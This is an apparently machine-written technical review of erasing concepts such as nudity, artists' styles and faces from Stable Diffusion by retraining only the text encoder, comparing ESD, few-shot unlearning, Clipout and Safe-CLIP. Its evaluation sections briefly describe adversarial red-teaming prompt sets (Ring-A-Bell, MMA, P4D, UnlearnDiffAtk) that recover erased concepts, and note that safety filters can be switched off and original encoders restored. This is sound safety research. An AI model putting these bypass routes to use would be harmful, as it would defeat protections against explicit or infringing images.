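# Erasing concepts from text-to-image models by fine-tuning only the text encoder

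## How a text encoder directs an image generator

A text-to-image model is a chain of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept when prompted. Researchers usually test it on Stable Diffusion, which the research group CompVis and its partners released with public weights in 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web pictures that includes adult material, so the model can produce nudity, imitate a named painter or draw a recognisable celebrity.

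Earlier remedies were cruder. The original release included a filter that censored explicit images, but anyone running the public code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours, but the model still generated nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the same 4,703 prompts through both versions, and a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

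Much of the early work on erasure retrained the denoiser, the network that generates the image. Other methods leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers. The retrained network, called the erased encoder, then replaces the original.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a text encoder, a denoiser, and a decoder that turns the denoiser's result into pixels. The encoder is the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that OpenAI built to match pictures with captions. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, each step of CLIP's training takes a batch of N image–caption pairs, raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs, and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers v1.4, describes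 the encoder as fixed and pretrained. The denoiser therefore trained on the output of this encoder and no other.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the sequence to 77 positions. The encoder, a transformer, turns these into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, one per position. Together these vectors form the token-level output, which has 59,136 numbers however short the prompt is.

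CLIP also has a pooled output, a single vector for the whole prompt. CLIP computes it by normalising the final layer's activation at the end marker and applying a linear projection. It uses this vector to compare a caption with an image, but CompVis specify that the denoiser in Stable Diffusion v1.4 receives the non-pooled output instead. A training loss computed only on the pooled vector therefore puts no direct constraint on most of what the denoiser receives.

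The denoiser in v1.4 is a U-Net, a convolutional network with attention layers. It works on a compressed version of the image, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, for a final picture of 512 × 512 pixels. The grid starts as pure random noise. At each of some 50 steps the U-Net predicts the noise in the grid and the sampler removes part of it. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) defines as

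$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here φ(z_t) stands for the U-Net's current features, τ(y) for the encoder's vectors for prompt y, and the W matrices are part of the denoiser. Each location in the image produces a query, scores it against the keys of all 77 positions, and receives a mixture of the values weighted by those scores. The denoiser uses the same 77 vectors at every step. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two later models, joint attention instead lets image and text representations update each other during generation.

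### What it means to change the encoder alone

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, a method that retrains only the encoder, write the whole model as

$$M = G \circ \tau,$$

where τ is the text encoder and G everything after it, the denoiser above all. An erasure method of this kind replaces τ by a retrained τ_θ and keeps G, so the new model is G ∘ τ_θ.

For any embedding z, there is some probability that G, starting from random noise, draws the unwanted concept. As long as G stays frozen, that probability is a fixed function of z. Retraining the encoder changes which embedding a prompt maps to, but not how likely G is to draw the concept from a given embedding. Erasure succeeds if prompts about nudity or Van Gogh now map to embeddings from which G draws something else, and it fails on any prompt that still leads G to draw the concept.

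### Where the style of Van Gogh ends up

If each word and the comma count as one token each, the prompt "a portrait in the style of Van Gogh, oil on canvas" has its start marker at position 0, "Van" and "Gogh" at 7 and 8, "canvas" at 12 and the end marker at 13. Padding fills positions 14 to 76.

CLIP's encoder uses causal attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The vectors at positions 0 to 6 would therefore be the same if the prompt named Vermeer instead. The remaining 70 of the 77 vectors can all contain information about the painter. They include those for "oil" and "canvas", which have no particular connection with him, and those at all 63 padding positions. If the name came at the start of the prompt, nearly every vector could contain information about him.

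In *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how much information the padding carries by masking chosen vectors in v1.4 and then generating an image. With the prompt "A photo of dog", a dog still appeared when they masked every word position, but it disappeared when they masked the first few padding positions as well. Masking positions 40 to 76 made little difference, so padding vectors carry less information the further they are from the words. They could also transfer a style by combining the word vectors of one prompt with the padding vectors of a description of the style, which is quite relevant to the Van Gogh case.

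*Padding Tone* (2025), by contrast, found that the encoders of three newer models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, put almost nothing useful into the padding. It tested this by replacing either the words or the padding with "clean" padding from an empty sequence, over 500 prompts with ten images each. The proposed explanation is that a frozen encoder never learned to use those positions for image generation. v1.4 also has a frozen encoder, but the study did not include it. The examples from Yu and colleagues are few and mostly judged by eye, but they come from v1.4, so it seems safest to assume that padding matters in that model.

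T5, a Google language model that serves as an additional encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, uses bidirectional attention, so every position draws on every other. In the same prompt, even the vectors at the opening "a" and at "portrait" can carry the style. With either encoder, an erasure method that corrects only the vectors at "Van" and "Gogh" leaves the style available to the denoiser at many other positions.

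### Why the empty prompt matters

Stable Diffusion does not simply follow the prompt. At every step it makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced this technique as a way to trade variety for fidelity. In the form that Gandikota and colleagues use,

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\right],$$

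where c is the embedding of the prompt, ∅ the condition that stands for "no prompt", and α the guidance scale.

As *DiG-IN* (2023) states, the "no prompt" condition is the CLIP encoding of the empty string, τ(""), which is again 77 vectors. The denoiser learned what this encoding means during training, when CompVis dropped the text for 10% of the examples. The encoder therefore encodes both the prompt and the empty string for every image, so the output is strictly G(τ(p), τ("")) rather than G(τ(p)).

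The default guidance scale is 7.5, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers*. Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\tilde\epsilon = 7.5\,\epsilon(z_t,c) - 6.5\,\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing).$$

If retraining shifts τ("") slightly and the denoiser's prediction for the empty prompt shifts with it, that error enters the result multiplied by −6.5 at every step of every image, whether or not the user's prompt involves the erased concept. The error may partly cancel if the prediction for the user's prompt shifts in the same direction, but nothing guarantees that it will.

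The start marker poses a related risk. Under causal attention, position 0 attends only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt, including the empty one. Yu and colleagues found that masking this vector alone spoils the image, although it has no meaning of its own. Retraining that changes this vector therefore affects every prompt. For both reasons, a preservation loss, the training term that keeps the encoder's output on harmless prompts close to the original, ought to cover the empty prompt. One could also compute τ("") once with the original encoder and store it, but this would not protect the start marker in ordinary prompts.

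### The alternative: retraining the denoiser

The standard example of the other approach is ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 and which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still uses as a baseline. ESD turns guidance against the concept. A frozen copy of the denoiser makes two predictions for a half-finished image, one with the concept's name c and one without. The copy under training then learns to match

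$$\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

whenever it receives c, so that the name now pushes the image away from the concept with strength η. This needs no training images, only the name and 1,000 update steps. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits things people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can turn up when the prompt does not mention it. The choice has a price: erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed parts of his manner from pictures in the style of other artists.

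### Reasons to choose the encoder, and the obvious worry

One reason to fine-tune only the text encoder is its size. In Stable Diffusion v1 it has about 123 million parameters, while the U-Net has about 860 million. Training can also be quick. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) reports that its encoder method removes Van Gogh's style in 7 to 8 seconds, compared with an hour for ESD-x. Not every encoder method is this fast, since some train against a stream of optimised attack prompts or need large datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) lists the need for a large, carefully built dataset as the main drawback of retraining CLIP, but some methods need little data. Fuchi and Takagi used four images, and Farashah and colleagues used 250 pairs of prompts.

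After training, generation takes the same amount of compute as before because the new encoder has the same architecture as the old one. Methods that add components to the denoiser can slow generation. Farashah and colleagues report a slowdown of about 20% for one such method, GLoCE.

This approach stands out because a text encoder with a concept erased can be reused. There are far fewer text encoders than image generators, and Fuchi and Takagi point out that people who make community versions of a model often leave its encoder fixed, so one edited encoder might work in many of those versions.

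They also argue that image fidelity should not suffer because the U-Net's parameters do not change, but that claim is too strong. The U-Net was trained only on the original encoder's vectors, so images may get worse if retraining the encoder produces vectors unlike any of those.

Another worry is that fine-tuning changes only the encoder τ in M = G ∘ τ, so the denoiser G can still generate everything it could before, and anyone who holds the weights can put the original encoder back.

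### How researchers measure erasure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which a detector still finds the erased concept in the image, so lower is better. For nudity, the usual detector is NudeNet, a classifier that looks for exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. Researchers choose the threshold for counting a detection. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6 for most tests but 0.45 for one of them. Percentages from papers with different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable. ASR also doesn't measure image quality, so a model that returned only grey rectangles would score zero.

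Hence the need for measures of quality. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares two sets of images by running both through an image-recognition network and treating each set's features as a Gaussian cloud. With means μ₁, μ₂ and covariances Σ₁, Σ₂,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike. To evaluate erasure, researchers generate images from harmless captions, typically from the COCO dataset, and compute FID against a reference set. The score depends on the reference set and heavily on the number of images. Farashah and colleagues report 13.96 for their encoder with 5,000 images and 46.50 with 1,000. Their table leaves the FID of the unmodified model blank, which suggests that the reference set is that model's own output. In that case, FID measures drift from the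 original model rather than realism.

CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, as the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.31 and 31 are the same result. Higher is better on prompts unrelated to the erased concept. On prompts for the erased concept, a lower score does not always mean better erasure. When Fuchi and Takagi compared ESD-x with their own method on erasing the Eiffel Tower, the tower was absent from both methods' sample pictures. ESD-x scored 0.111 on prompts for the tower and their method 0.212, because the ESD-x pictures had nothing to do with the prompt, while theirs still showed a tower of some kind.

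LPIPS measures the perceptual distance between two images using the internal features of a vision network instead of raw pixels. Researchers often use it to test style removal by comparing the pictures a model generates from the same prompt before and after erasure. A good result is a large distance on prompts that name the erased artist and a small distance on prompts that name other artists. However, a large distance shows only that the picture changed, possibly into a different painting in the same style.

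### The test prompts

The 796 and 417 images above came from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users in seven categories of inappropriate content. The users did not write these prompts to attack an erased model, so I2P tests ordinary use, including prompts that lead to nudity without naming it. Researchers may report the number of images with a detection or the number of body parts detected. These counts differ because one image can contain several body parts.

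The other common tests use adversarial prompts, written or optimised to bring back an erased concept. Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D are sets of such prompts from red-teaming tools. Farashah and colleagues use them as black-box tests, in which the attacker cannot use the weights of the model under attack. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion v1.4 has an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.20% on MMA, 98.13% on Ring-A-Bell and 86.40% on P4D.

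UnlearnDiffAtk, which some papers shorten to UnlearnDiff, is a white-box test in which the attacker has the erased model's weights and optimises prompts against that model. Ring-A-Bell and MMA also have white-box variants, so a score under either name is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. The difference matters a lot for an erased encoder, because a ready-made list of prompts can fail simply by being suited to a different encoder, whereas a new search can look for prompts that still produce the concept after retraining.

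## Erasing a concept without naming a replacement: few-shot unlearning and Clipout

Many erasure methods need an anchor prompt, a safer or more general prompt that training moves the concept towards. For example, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) retrains the denoiser to treat "Grumpy Cat" as "cat". *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) instead trains the text encoder to map a name such as "Joe Biden" to "a person".

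Someone has to choose the anchor, and they can choose badly. Fuchi and Takagi asked ChatGPT for anchors when they tested UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which rewrites the denoiser's cross-attention weights with a formula. ChatGPT proposed "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, and the edited model generated Paris cityscapes. For Grumpy Cat, it proposed "Internet Meme", and image quality dropped badly.

Few-shot unlearning and Clipout do not use an anchor. Both damage the encoder's representation of a concept without specifying what the denoiser should generate instead.

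### Textual inversion in reverse

Few-shot unlearning, from 2024, adapts a technique for teaching a model something new. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, called it textual inversion. They start with three to five pictures of, say, one particular cat, and add a made-up word S* to the encoder's vocabulary. Each training step adds random noise n to one of the pictures and puts S* into a neutral sentence y, such as "A photo of S*". The denoiser then predicts the noise, and the error sends a gradient back through the denoiser and the encoder. Both stay frozen. Only v, the input vector for S*, changes:

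$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\|n - \epsilon(z_t, \tau(y))\|^2.$$

After 5,000 steps, S* works like an ordinary word for that cat.

Fuchi and Takagi asked whether a similar technique could make a model forget. They flip the sign of the loss and train the encoder's weights θ instead of a new word:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|n - \epsilon(z_t, \tau_\theta(y^*))\|^2.$$

Here the pictures show the concept to remove, and the caption y* contains its real name. The frozen denoiser's squared error measures how well the embedding helps to reconstruct those pictures, and training increases this error. The error has no upper limit, so training has no natural end point, and Fuchi and Takagi stop after a fixed number of passes. *Ablating Concepts* started with the same idea, maximising the denoiser's training loss while restraining its weights, before turning to anchors.

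### Eight or ten updates

The method trains the encoder's last self-attention layer and the MLPs in all 12 layers, which are the feed-forward blocks that process each position separately. Together these have about 59 million parameters, nearly half of the encoder. The choice follows earlier work that located language models' knowledge in their MLPs. In a comparison on Snoopy, training only the MLPs also erased the character, but more slowly, while training only the first self-attention layer did not erase him.

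With four images and a batch size of two, one pass over the data makes two updates. Fuchi and Takagi use four passes for proper nouns and five for common nouns, so training takes eight or ten updates, compared with 1,000 for ESD-x. Training finishes in 7 to 8 seconds mainly because there are so few updates. The encoder's small size matters less, because every update still backpropagates through the whole U-Net. The method is no longer unusual in its speed, since *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also reports an edit that takes only a few seconds.

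The pictures affect how well the concept is erased. When pure noise replaced them, the Eiffel Tower stayed clearly recognisable. With two pictures, it still appeared but was harder to make out in some images.

### What the scores show

The best-looking result is on Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified object classes. Fuchi and Takagi erased the classes, generated 100 images of each and ran a strong image classifier on them. It recognised the class in 2.6% of the images on average, against 85% before erasure. Recognition of French horns and tench (a fish) fell to 0% after a single pass. Recognition of golf balls fell more slowly, at 100%, 92%, 45%, 26% and 15% over the five passes.

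A year later, the same researchers tested 11 other erasure methods on 18 concepts in *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025). All the methods successfully erased three Imagenette classes, with no significant difference between them, but many did badly on cats, dogs or frogs. Success on Imagenette is therefore weak evidence that a method can erase harder concepts. Few-shot unlearning was not among the 11 methods.

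In their 2024 results, Fuchi and Takagi show "church" and "parachute" as failed erasures, yet their table lists a detection rate of 0% for both. A possible explanation for "church" is that the classifier has 1,000 labels to choose from and may label a building "monastery" when most people would call it a church.

For side effects, the broad measures look excellent. On 30,000 COCO captions, FID was 13.90 for the original model, 13.49 after erasing the Eiffel Tower and 13.95 after erasing Monet's style. The CLIP score barely moved. Concepts close to the target did worse:

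| Erased concept | Prompts about | CLIP score before | CLIP score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | 0.256 | 0.212 |
| Eiffel Tower | Tokyo Tower | 0.283 | 0.262 |
| Eiffel Tower | Triumphal arch | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| Monet's style | Monet | 0.276 | 0.179 |
| Monet's style | Van Gogh | 0.264 | 0.207 |
| Monet's style | Picasso | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Erasing Monet lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts by 0.057, more than the Eiffel Tower's score fell when the tower was itself the target. The FID for Van Gogh prompts, measured against the original model's pictures, was also high, at 252 compared with 49 for UCE. Fuchi and Takagi object that this comparison favours methods trained to reproduce the original model's output. That's a fair point about FID, but the CLIP score also fell, and it doesn't use reference pictures.

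(The comparison with ESD-x on Monet is best ignored. Its three CLIP scores are identical to those of the unmodified model, while its FID for Van Gogh prompts is 232, so one of the two is probably an error.)

The loss has no preservation term, so stopping early is the only protection for other concepts. Protecting them gets harder as more concepts are erased. Fuchi and Takagi removed tench, English springers and chainsaws one after another, with three passes each. The detection rate for churches, which they had not erased, fell from 94% after the first removal to 85% after the third. A fourth pass damaged other concepts significantly.

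### Why Snoopy turns into a dog

After erasure, "Snoopy in cyberpunk style" produces a dog and "A Grumpy cat laying in the sun" produces an ordinary cat, although the loss doesn't specify either replacement. Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to the small size of the change, since eight small updates move an embedding only a short distance and the concepts nearest to Snoopy are other dogs. They suggest that "church" is harder to erase because it covers a large region of the encoder's space, so a small change keeps the embedding within that region.

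The training pictures also influence what replaces the concept. With real photographs, the Eiffel Tower became some other tower, but with four generated pictures it became a building.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they look. "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat" and "Eiffel Tower" contains "tower", so the prompt still names the general category even if the encoder has lost the specific concept. "Snoopy" and "banana", which turned into something like a fruit, are better examples. All of the evidence comes from sample pictures, with no score for how often a sensible alternative replaces the erased concept.

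*Set You Straight* (2025) warns that methods that only push away from a concept can disrupt generation in its early steps, causing visual artifacts or unintended content.

### Clipout: training masked copies apart

*Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples* (Liu and Mu, NeurIPS 2025) introduces Clipout, which also does without pictures and the denoiser. It needs only the text encoder and a prompt that describes the concept. Clipout encodes the prompt as a vector z, makes N copies of it and sets randomly chosen entries of each copy to zero. It then trains the encoder to push the copies apart, treating them as negatives, whereas other contrastive methods treat such masked copies as positives, examples that share a meaning and belong close together.

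Write m_i for the i-th mask, a vector of zeros and ones, ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, s for cosine similarity and T for a temperature that sets how sharply the loss reacts to similarity. The loss is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{e^{s(z\odot m_i,\; z\odot m_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z\odot m_i,\; z\odot m_j)/T}}.$$

Every copy has similarity 1 with itself, so the numerator is constant. The loss can fall only if the copies become less similar to one another.

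For example, a prompt's embedding might be z = (1, 2, 2), with T = 1. The first mask removes the last entry and leaves (1, 2, 0), and the second removes the first entry and leaves (0, 2, 2). Their cosine similarity is 4/(√5 · √8) ≈ 0.63, which gives a loss of log(e + e^0.63) − 1 ≈ 0.53. If an update to the encoder changes the same prompt's embedding to (2, 1, 2), which has the same length, the masked copies become (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). Their similarity is 0.2 and the loss is 0.37. Clipout then draws new masks and repeats the step.

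The cosine similarity of two masked copies is never below zero, because their dot product is a sum of squares, one for each entry that survives both masks. Liu and Mu are therefore wrong to write that a pair tends to become "two vectors in opposite directions". The similarity depends on how the squared length of z is divided among its entries, not on their signs. If each entry survives with probability 1/2, two copies of a long, evenly spread vector have a similarity of about 0.5. If a single entry grows until it holds 90% of the squared length, the average falls to about 0.43. Training can distort an embedding this way, but the copies don't scatter as cleanly as Liu and Mu describe.

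### Does the theory protect other concepts?

Clipout has no preservation loss either. Liu and Mu argue that other concepts remain "largely unaffected" because of uniformity, the property that an encoder's outputs, scaled to length 1, spread evenly over the unit sphere. In contrastive learning theory, an even spread retains the most information. As the number of masks grows, the Clipout loss approaches an expression that is smallest when the vectors in it are uniform on the sphere. They use another proposition to extend uniformity from the masked copies to the full embeddings.

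The proposition assumes, without proof, that the masked copies become uniform. It also assumes that the entries of z are independent. The uniformity assumption is false for copies of a single prompt's embedding, because masked copies of one vector never have negative similarity, whereas half of all pairs of directions drawn uniformly from a sphere do.

A bigger problem is that uniformity measures how embeddings spread out, not where each one lies. Rotating all the embeddings together would preserve their spread, but the frozen denoiser could then fail even on a prompt for a cat. The loss includes only the target prompt, so experiments are needed to check whether the model can still generate cats.

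### The likeness or the face?

Liu and Mu tested Clipout on people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They first taught the model a person with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on a few photographs until a rare token, here "sks", stands for that person. They then erased the person and compared "a photo of sks person" with the related prompt "a photo of female person":

| Measure | "sks person", before → after | "female person", before → after |
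|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (×100) | 27.32 → 23.23 | 27.05 → 27.15 |
| Images with no detected face | 6% → 94% | 0% → 3% |
| Face similarity to the person | 0.66 → 0.33 | 0.28 → 0.31 |

The erasure is very selective by CLIP score, which fell 4.09 for the target and rose 0.10 for its neighbour. The second row is less encouraging, because the detector found no face in 94% of the target images.

The two face measures come from work on face privacy. *Towards Prompt-robust Face Privacy Protection via Adversarial Decoupling Augmentation Framework* (2023) uses them to test ways of altering photographs so that DreamBooth cannot copy the person in them. A ruined picture counts as a success in that setting, so a high failure rate is a good result. Erasure has a stricter goal. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi argue that a model from which Elon Musk has been erased should ideally generate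 a different person when prompted with "a photo of Elon Musk".

By that standard Clipout mostly removed the face. Similarity can only be computed when a face is detected, so the 0.33 describes about 6% of the images. In those images, the likeness does seem to be gone, because 0.33 is close to the 0.31 for "female person". *CAT* (2025) multiplies the face detection rate by the similarity, which hides the missing faces. Clipout's score of 0.06 × 0.33 ≈ 0.02 looks like near-perfect erasure mainly because so few images have a detectable face. In the same test ESD left a detectable face in 67% of the images, with a similarity of 0.24, a result closer to "a human who is someone else".

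The token "sks" is also easy to erase because it means almost nothing apart from the person DreamBooth attached to it, whereas a real name shares its parts with many other people's names. Even so, erasing it sometimes affected related concepts. When Liu and Mu introduced the person with LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, and then applied Clipout, the share of "male person" images without a detected face rose from 2% to 14%.

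The erased prompt still contained the word "person", and "female person" still produced a face 97% of the time, so Clipout seems to have broken the embedding of the whole prompt and not just the part that came from "sks". Few-shot unlearning replaced Grumpy Cat with another cat. It is hard to tell from these scores what Clipout produced instead of the person's face, because the scores would be much the same for a person seen from behind, an empty room or a smear of colour.

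## Safe-CLIP: teaching the encoder to read unsafe prompts as safe ones

Few-shot unlearning and Clipout remove one concept at a time, without specifying what should replace it. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) instead wanted a single encoder that ignores unsuitable content in general, including sex, violence, hate and drug use. They paired every unsafe training sentence with a specific safe one. The resulting CLIP could replace the original in an image generator, a search engine or a chatbot that describes pictures.

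Let p* be an unsafe sentence and c(p*) the same sentence with the unsafe content taken out. With τ for the original encoder and τ_θ for the retrained one, the target condition is

$$\tau_\theta(p^*) \approx \tau_\theta(c(p^*)) \approx \tau(c(p^*)).$$

Safe-CLIP aims to stop unsafe content from affecting the embedding. It also aims to keep the old embeddings for harmless sentences, so the new encoder should work with a denoiser trained on the old one. If it achieves both aims, the denoiser receives a familiar embedding for an unsafe prompt and draws something harmless.

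Training CLIP from scratch on cleaner data, the obvious alternative, did little to reduce the retrieval of unsafe images in the one case that Poppi and colleagues tested. They used unsafe sentences to search a pool of 1,000 images of nudity or pornography and 10,000 random web images. With the original CLIP, the top result was one of the 1,000 in 57.1% of searches. The figure was 55.6% with a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, a dataset filtered for such content, and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP.

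### Making unsafe sentences from safe ones

Poppi and colleagues took harmless captions from COCO and used a fine-tuned language model to rewrite each one as an unsafe sentence. The original caption serves as the cleaned version of that sentence. They then used an image generator to make a picture for each unsafe sentence. The resulting dataset, ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), has 165,000 quadruplets, each with a safe caption, its photo, an unsafe sentence and an unsafe picture. The unsafe sentences cover 20 categories, including nudity, blood, cruelty, theft, weapons and obscene gestures.

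Twenty people checked a sample of 1,000 quadruplets. They judged 89.6% of the unsafe sentences to be unsafe, and 82.8% to be consistent in meaning with the original caption. But some pairs have very little in common, such as one in which "white flowers in a vase with arranged leaves" became a sentence about bodies and organs in a morgue. The second sentence doesn't mention flowers, so the encoder can hardly learn to recover them from it. At most, it can learn to place sentences about corpses somewhere among ordinary photo captions.

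The wide range of categories also limits users' control. Someone who wants to block nudity but still draw battle scenes cannot do so, because the same training suppresses both.

### Four losses

Two losses redirect unsafe sentences and two preserve safe ones. Each pair consists of a cosine term and a contrastive term. For a batch of N sentence pairs, the text parts of the cosine terms are

$$L_{\text{redirect}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\tau_\theta(p_i^*),\,\tau(p_i)\big), \qquad L_{\text{preserve}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(\tau_\theta(p_i),\,\tau(p_i)\big).$$

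The redirection term moves each unsafe sentence towards the original encoder's embedding of its paired safe caption, p_i. The preservation term keeps the safe caption's own embedding where it was. Neither term can go below −1, so training has a natural end point, which the loss in few-shot unlearning lacks.

The preservation term starts at exactly −1, because the encoder has not changed yet. The redirection term starts at about −0.82, judging by the average similarity between paired sentences that Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) report in the first version of the work, *Removing NSFW Concepts from Vision-and-Language Models*. ("NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".)

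The contrastive terms resemble CLIP's original training. In a batch of 128, the redirection version raises the similarity between an unsafe sentence and the photo for its safe caption, and lowers the similarity between that sentence and the other 127 photos. It also compares each photo with the 128 sentences in the same way. The preservation version does the same with the safe captions. These terms keep sentences with different meanings apart, because an encoder that gave every sentence the same embedding would do no better than chance among the 128 options, with a loss of log 128 ≈ 4.85 in each direction.

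The total loss is a weighted sum of the four terms. The cosine terms probably matter more for image generation, since only they use the original text embeddings, which the denoiser was trained on. The contrastive terms can also decrease if captions move closer to their photos than CLIP originally put them. That helps a search engine but could make the embeddings less like those the denoiser was trained on.

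### Training both halves of CLIP

The final version of Safe-CLIP also retrains CLIP's image encoder, with matching loss terms that give an unsafe picture the embedding of its safe counterpart. It trains both encoders with rank-16 LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this means training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Adding BA to W after training gives an encoder of the original size, and the finished checkpoint contains no separate copy of the old weights.

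Stable Diffusion uses only Safe-CLIP's text encoder. Every term in the formulas pairs one trainable encoder with a frozen one, so training the image encoder should have no effect on the text encoder. The first version of Safe-CLIP used the same four text terms but kept the image encoder frozen, and its results fit this reading fairly well. It reduced unsafe images on I2P to 21.9%, compared with 22.2% for the final version. The final version did better on ViSU prompts, at 3.6% compared with 5.3%.

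### Results with Stable Diffusion v1.4

Poppi and colleagues generated five images for each prompt and checked them for unsafe content with two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16. Q16 covers a wider range of inappropriate content than NudeNet. They also tested two methods that leave the weights unchanged. Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description of what the image should avoid. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a separate guidance term that steers the image away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts.

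| Setup | Unsafe images, I2P prompts | Unsafe images, ViSU prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 35.7% | 26.2% |
| Negative prompts | 24.4% | 16.9% |
| SLD, strong setting | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 22.2% | 3.6% |
| Safe-CLIP and SLD, strong setting | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Safe-CLIP removed 86% of the unsafe images on ViSU prompts but only 38% on I2P. No single topic explains the weaker result, since the reduction was between 35% and 43% in all seven I2P categories. (The absolute levels need some caution. Elsewhere the same paper gives 43.8%, not 26.2%, as the share of unsafe images that the unmodified model produces from ViSU's unsafe test sentences.)

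The same language model generated ViSU's training and test sentences, all in the COCO style. People wrote the I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion, and the prompts' most frequent words include "realistic", "detailed" and "portrait". GPT-3.5 classified only 13.9% of I2P prompts as unsafe, compared with 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe sentences, yet the unmodified model produced unsafe images more often from I2P.

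This probably explains much of the gap. Safe-CLIP learned to neutralise explicit language, which many I2P prompts don't contain. The unfamiliar style may matter too, and the experiments don't separate the two causes. For ordinary use, 22.2% is the more realistic figure. Later papers also tested Safe-CLIP on adversarial prompts, which are harder.

On I2P, negative prompting came within 2.2 points of Safe-CLIP without any training, and the strong setting of SLD did much better than either. But SLD damaged ordinary images more than Safe-CLIP did. On 30,000 COCO captions, SLD raised FID from 14.7 to 19.2 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.266 to 0.239, while Safe-CLIP raised FID to 15.7 and lowered the CLIP score to 0.259. Safe-CLIP's small losses are encouraging, but *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues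 that these two scores are too coarse to catch wrong colours or object counts.

Combining Safe-CLIP with strong SLD added little on I2P. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, for which Poppi and colleagues trained a separate safe encoder, the combination produced 16.6% unsafe images, compared with 12.4% for SLD alone. They suggest that strong guidance does not work well with the altered embeddings. A more specific explanation is that SLD encodes its list of unsafe concepts with the same text encoder. If Safe-CLIP maps those words to safe embeddings, the guidance has much less to steer away from.

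Poppi and colleagues also compared Safe-CLIP with ESD, the denoiser method. They used a released ESD model with nudity erased, so only the sexual category is a fair test. On I2P prompts in that category, 17.7% of images were unsafe with ESD and 15.9% with Safe-CLIP, a small difference. On ViSU, the figures were 8.6% and 4.1%, but Safe-CLIP had the advantage of training on similar sentences.

### Why retrieval improved

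CLIP can also search for images by ranking them on their similarity to a sentence. The conference version of the paper, *Safe-CLIP* (ECCV 2024), reports how often the correct photo ranked first. For unsafe sentences, the search covered both safe and unsafe images, and the correct result was the photo for the original safe caption.

| Encoder | Safe caption finds its photo | Unsafe sentence finds the safe photo |
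|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuned on safe data only | 49.9% | 1.6% |
| Safe-CLIP without the cosine terms | 41.9% | 8.2% |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.9% | 8.0% |

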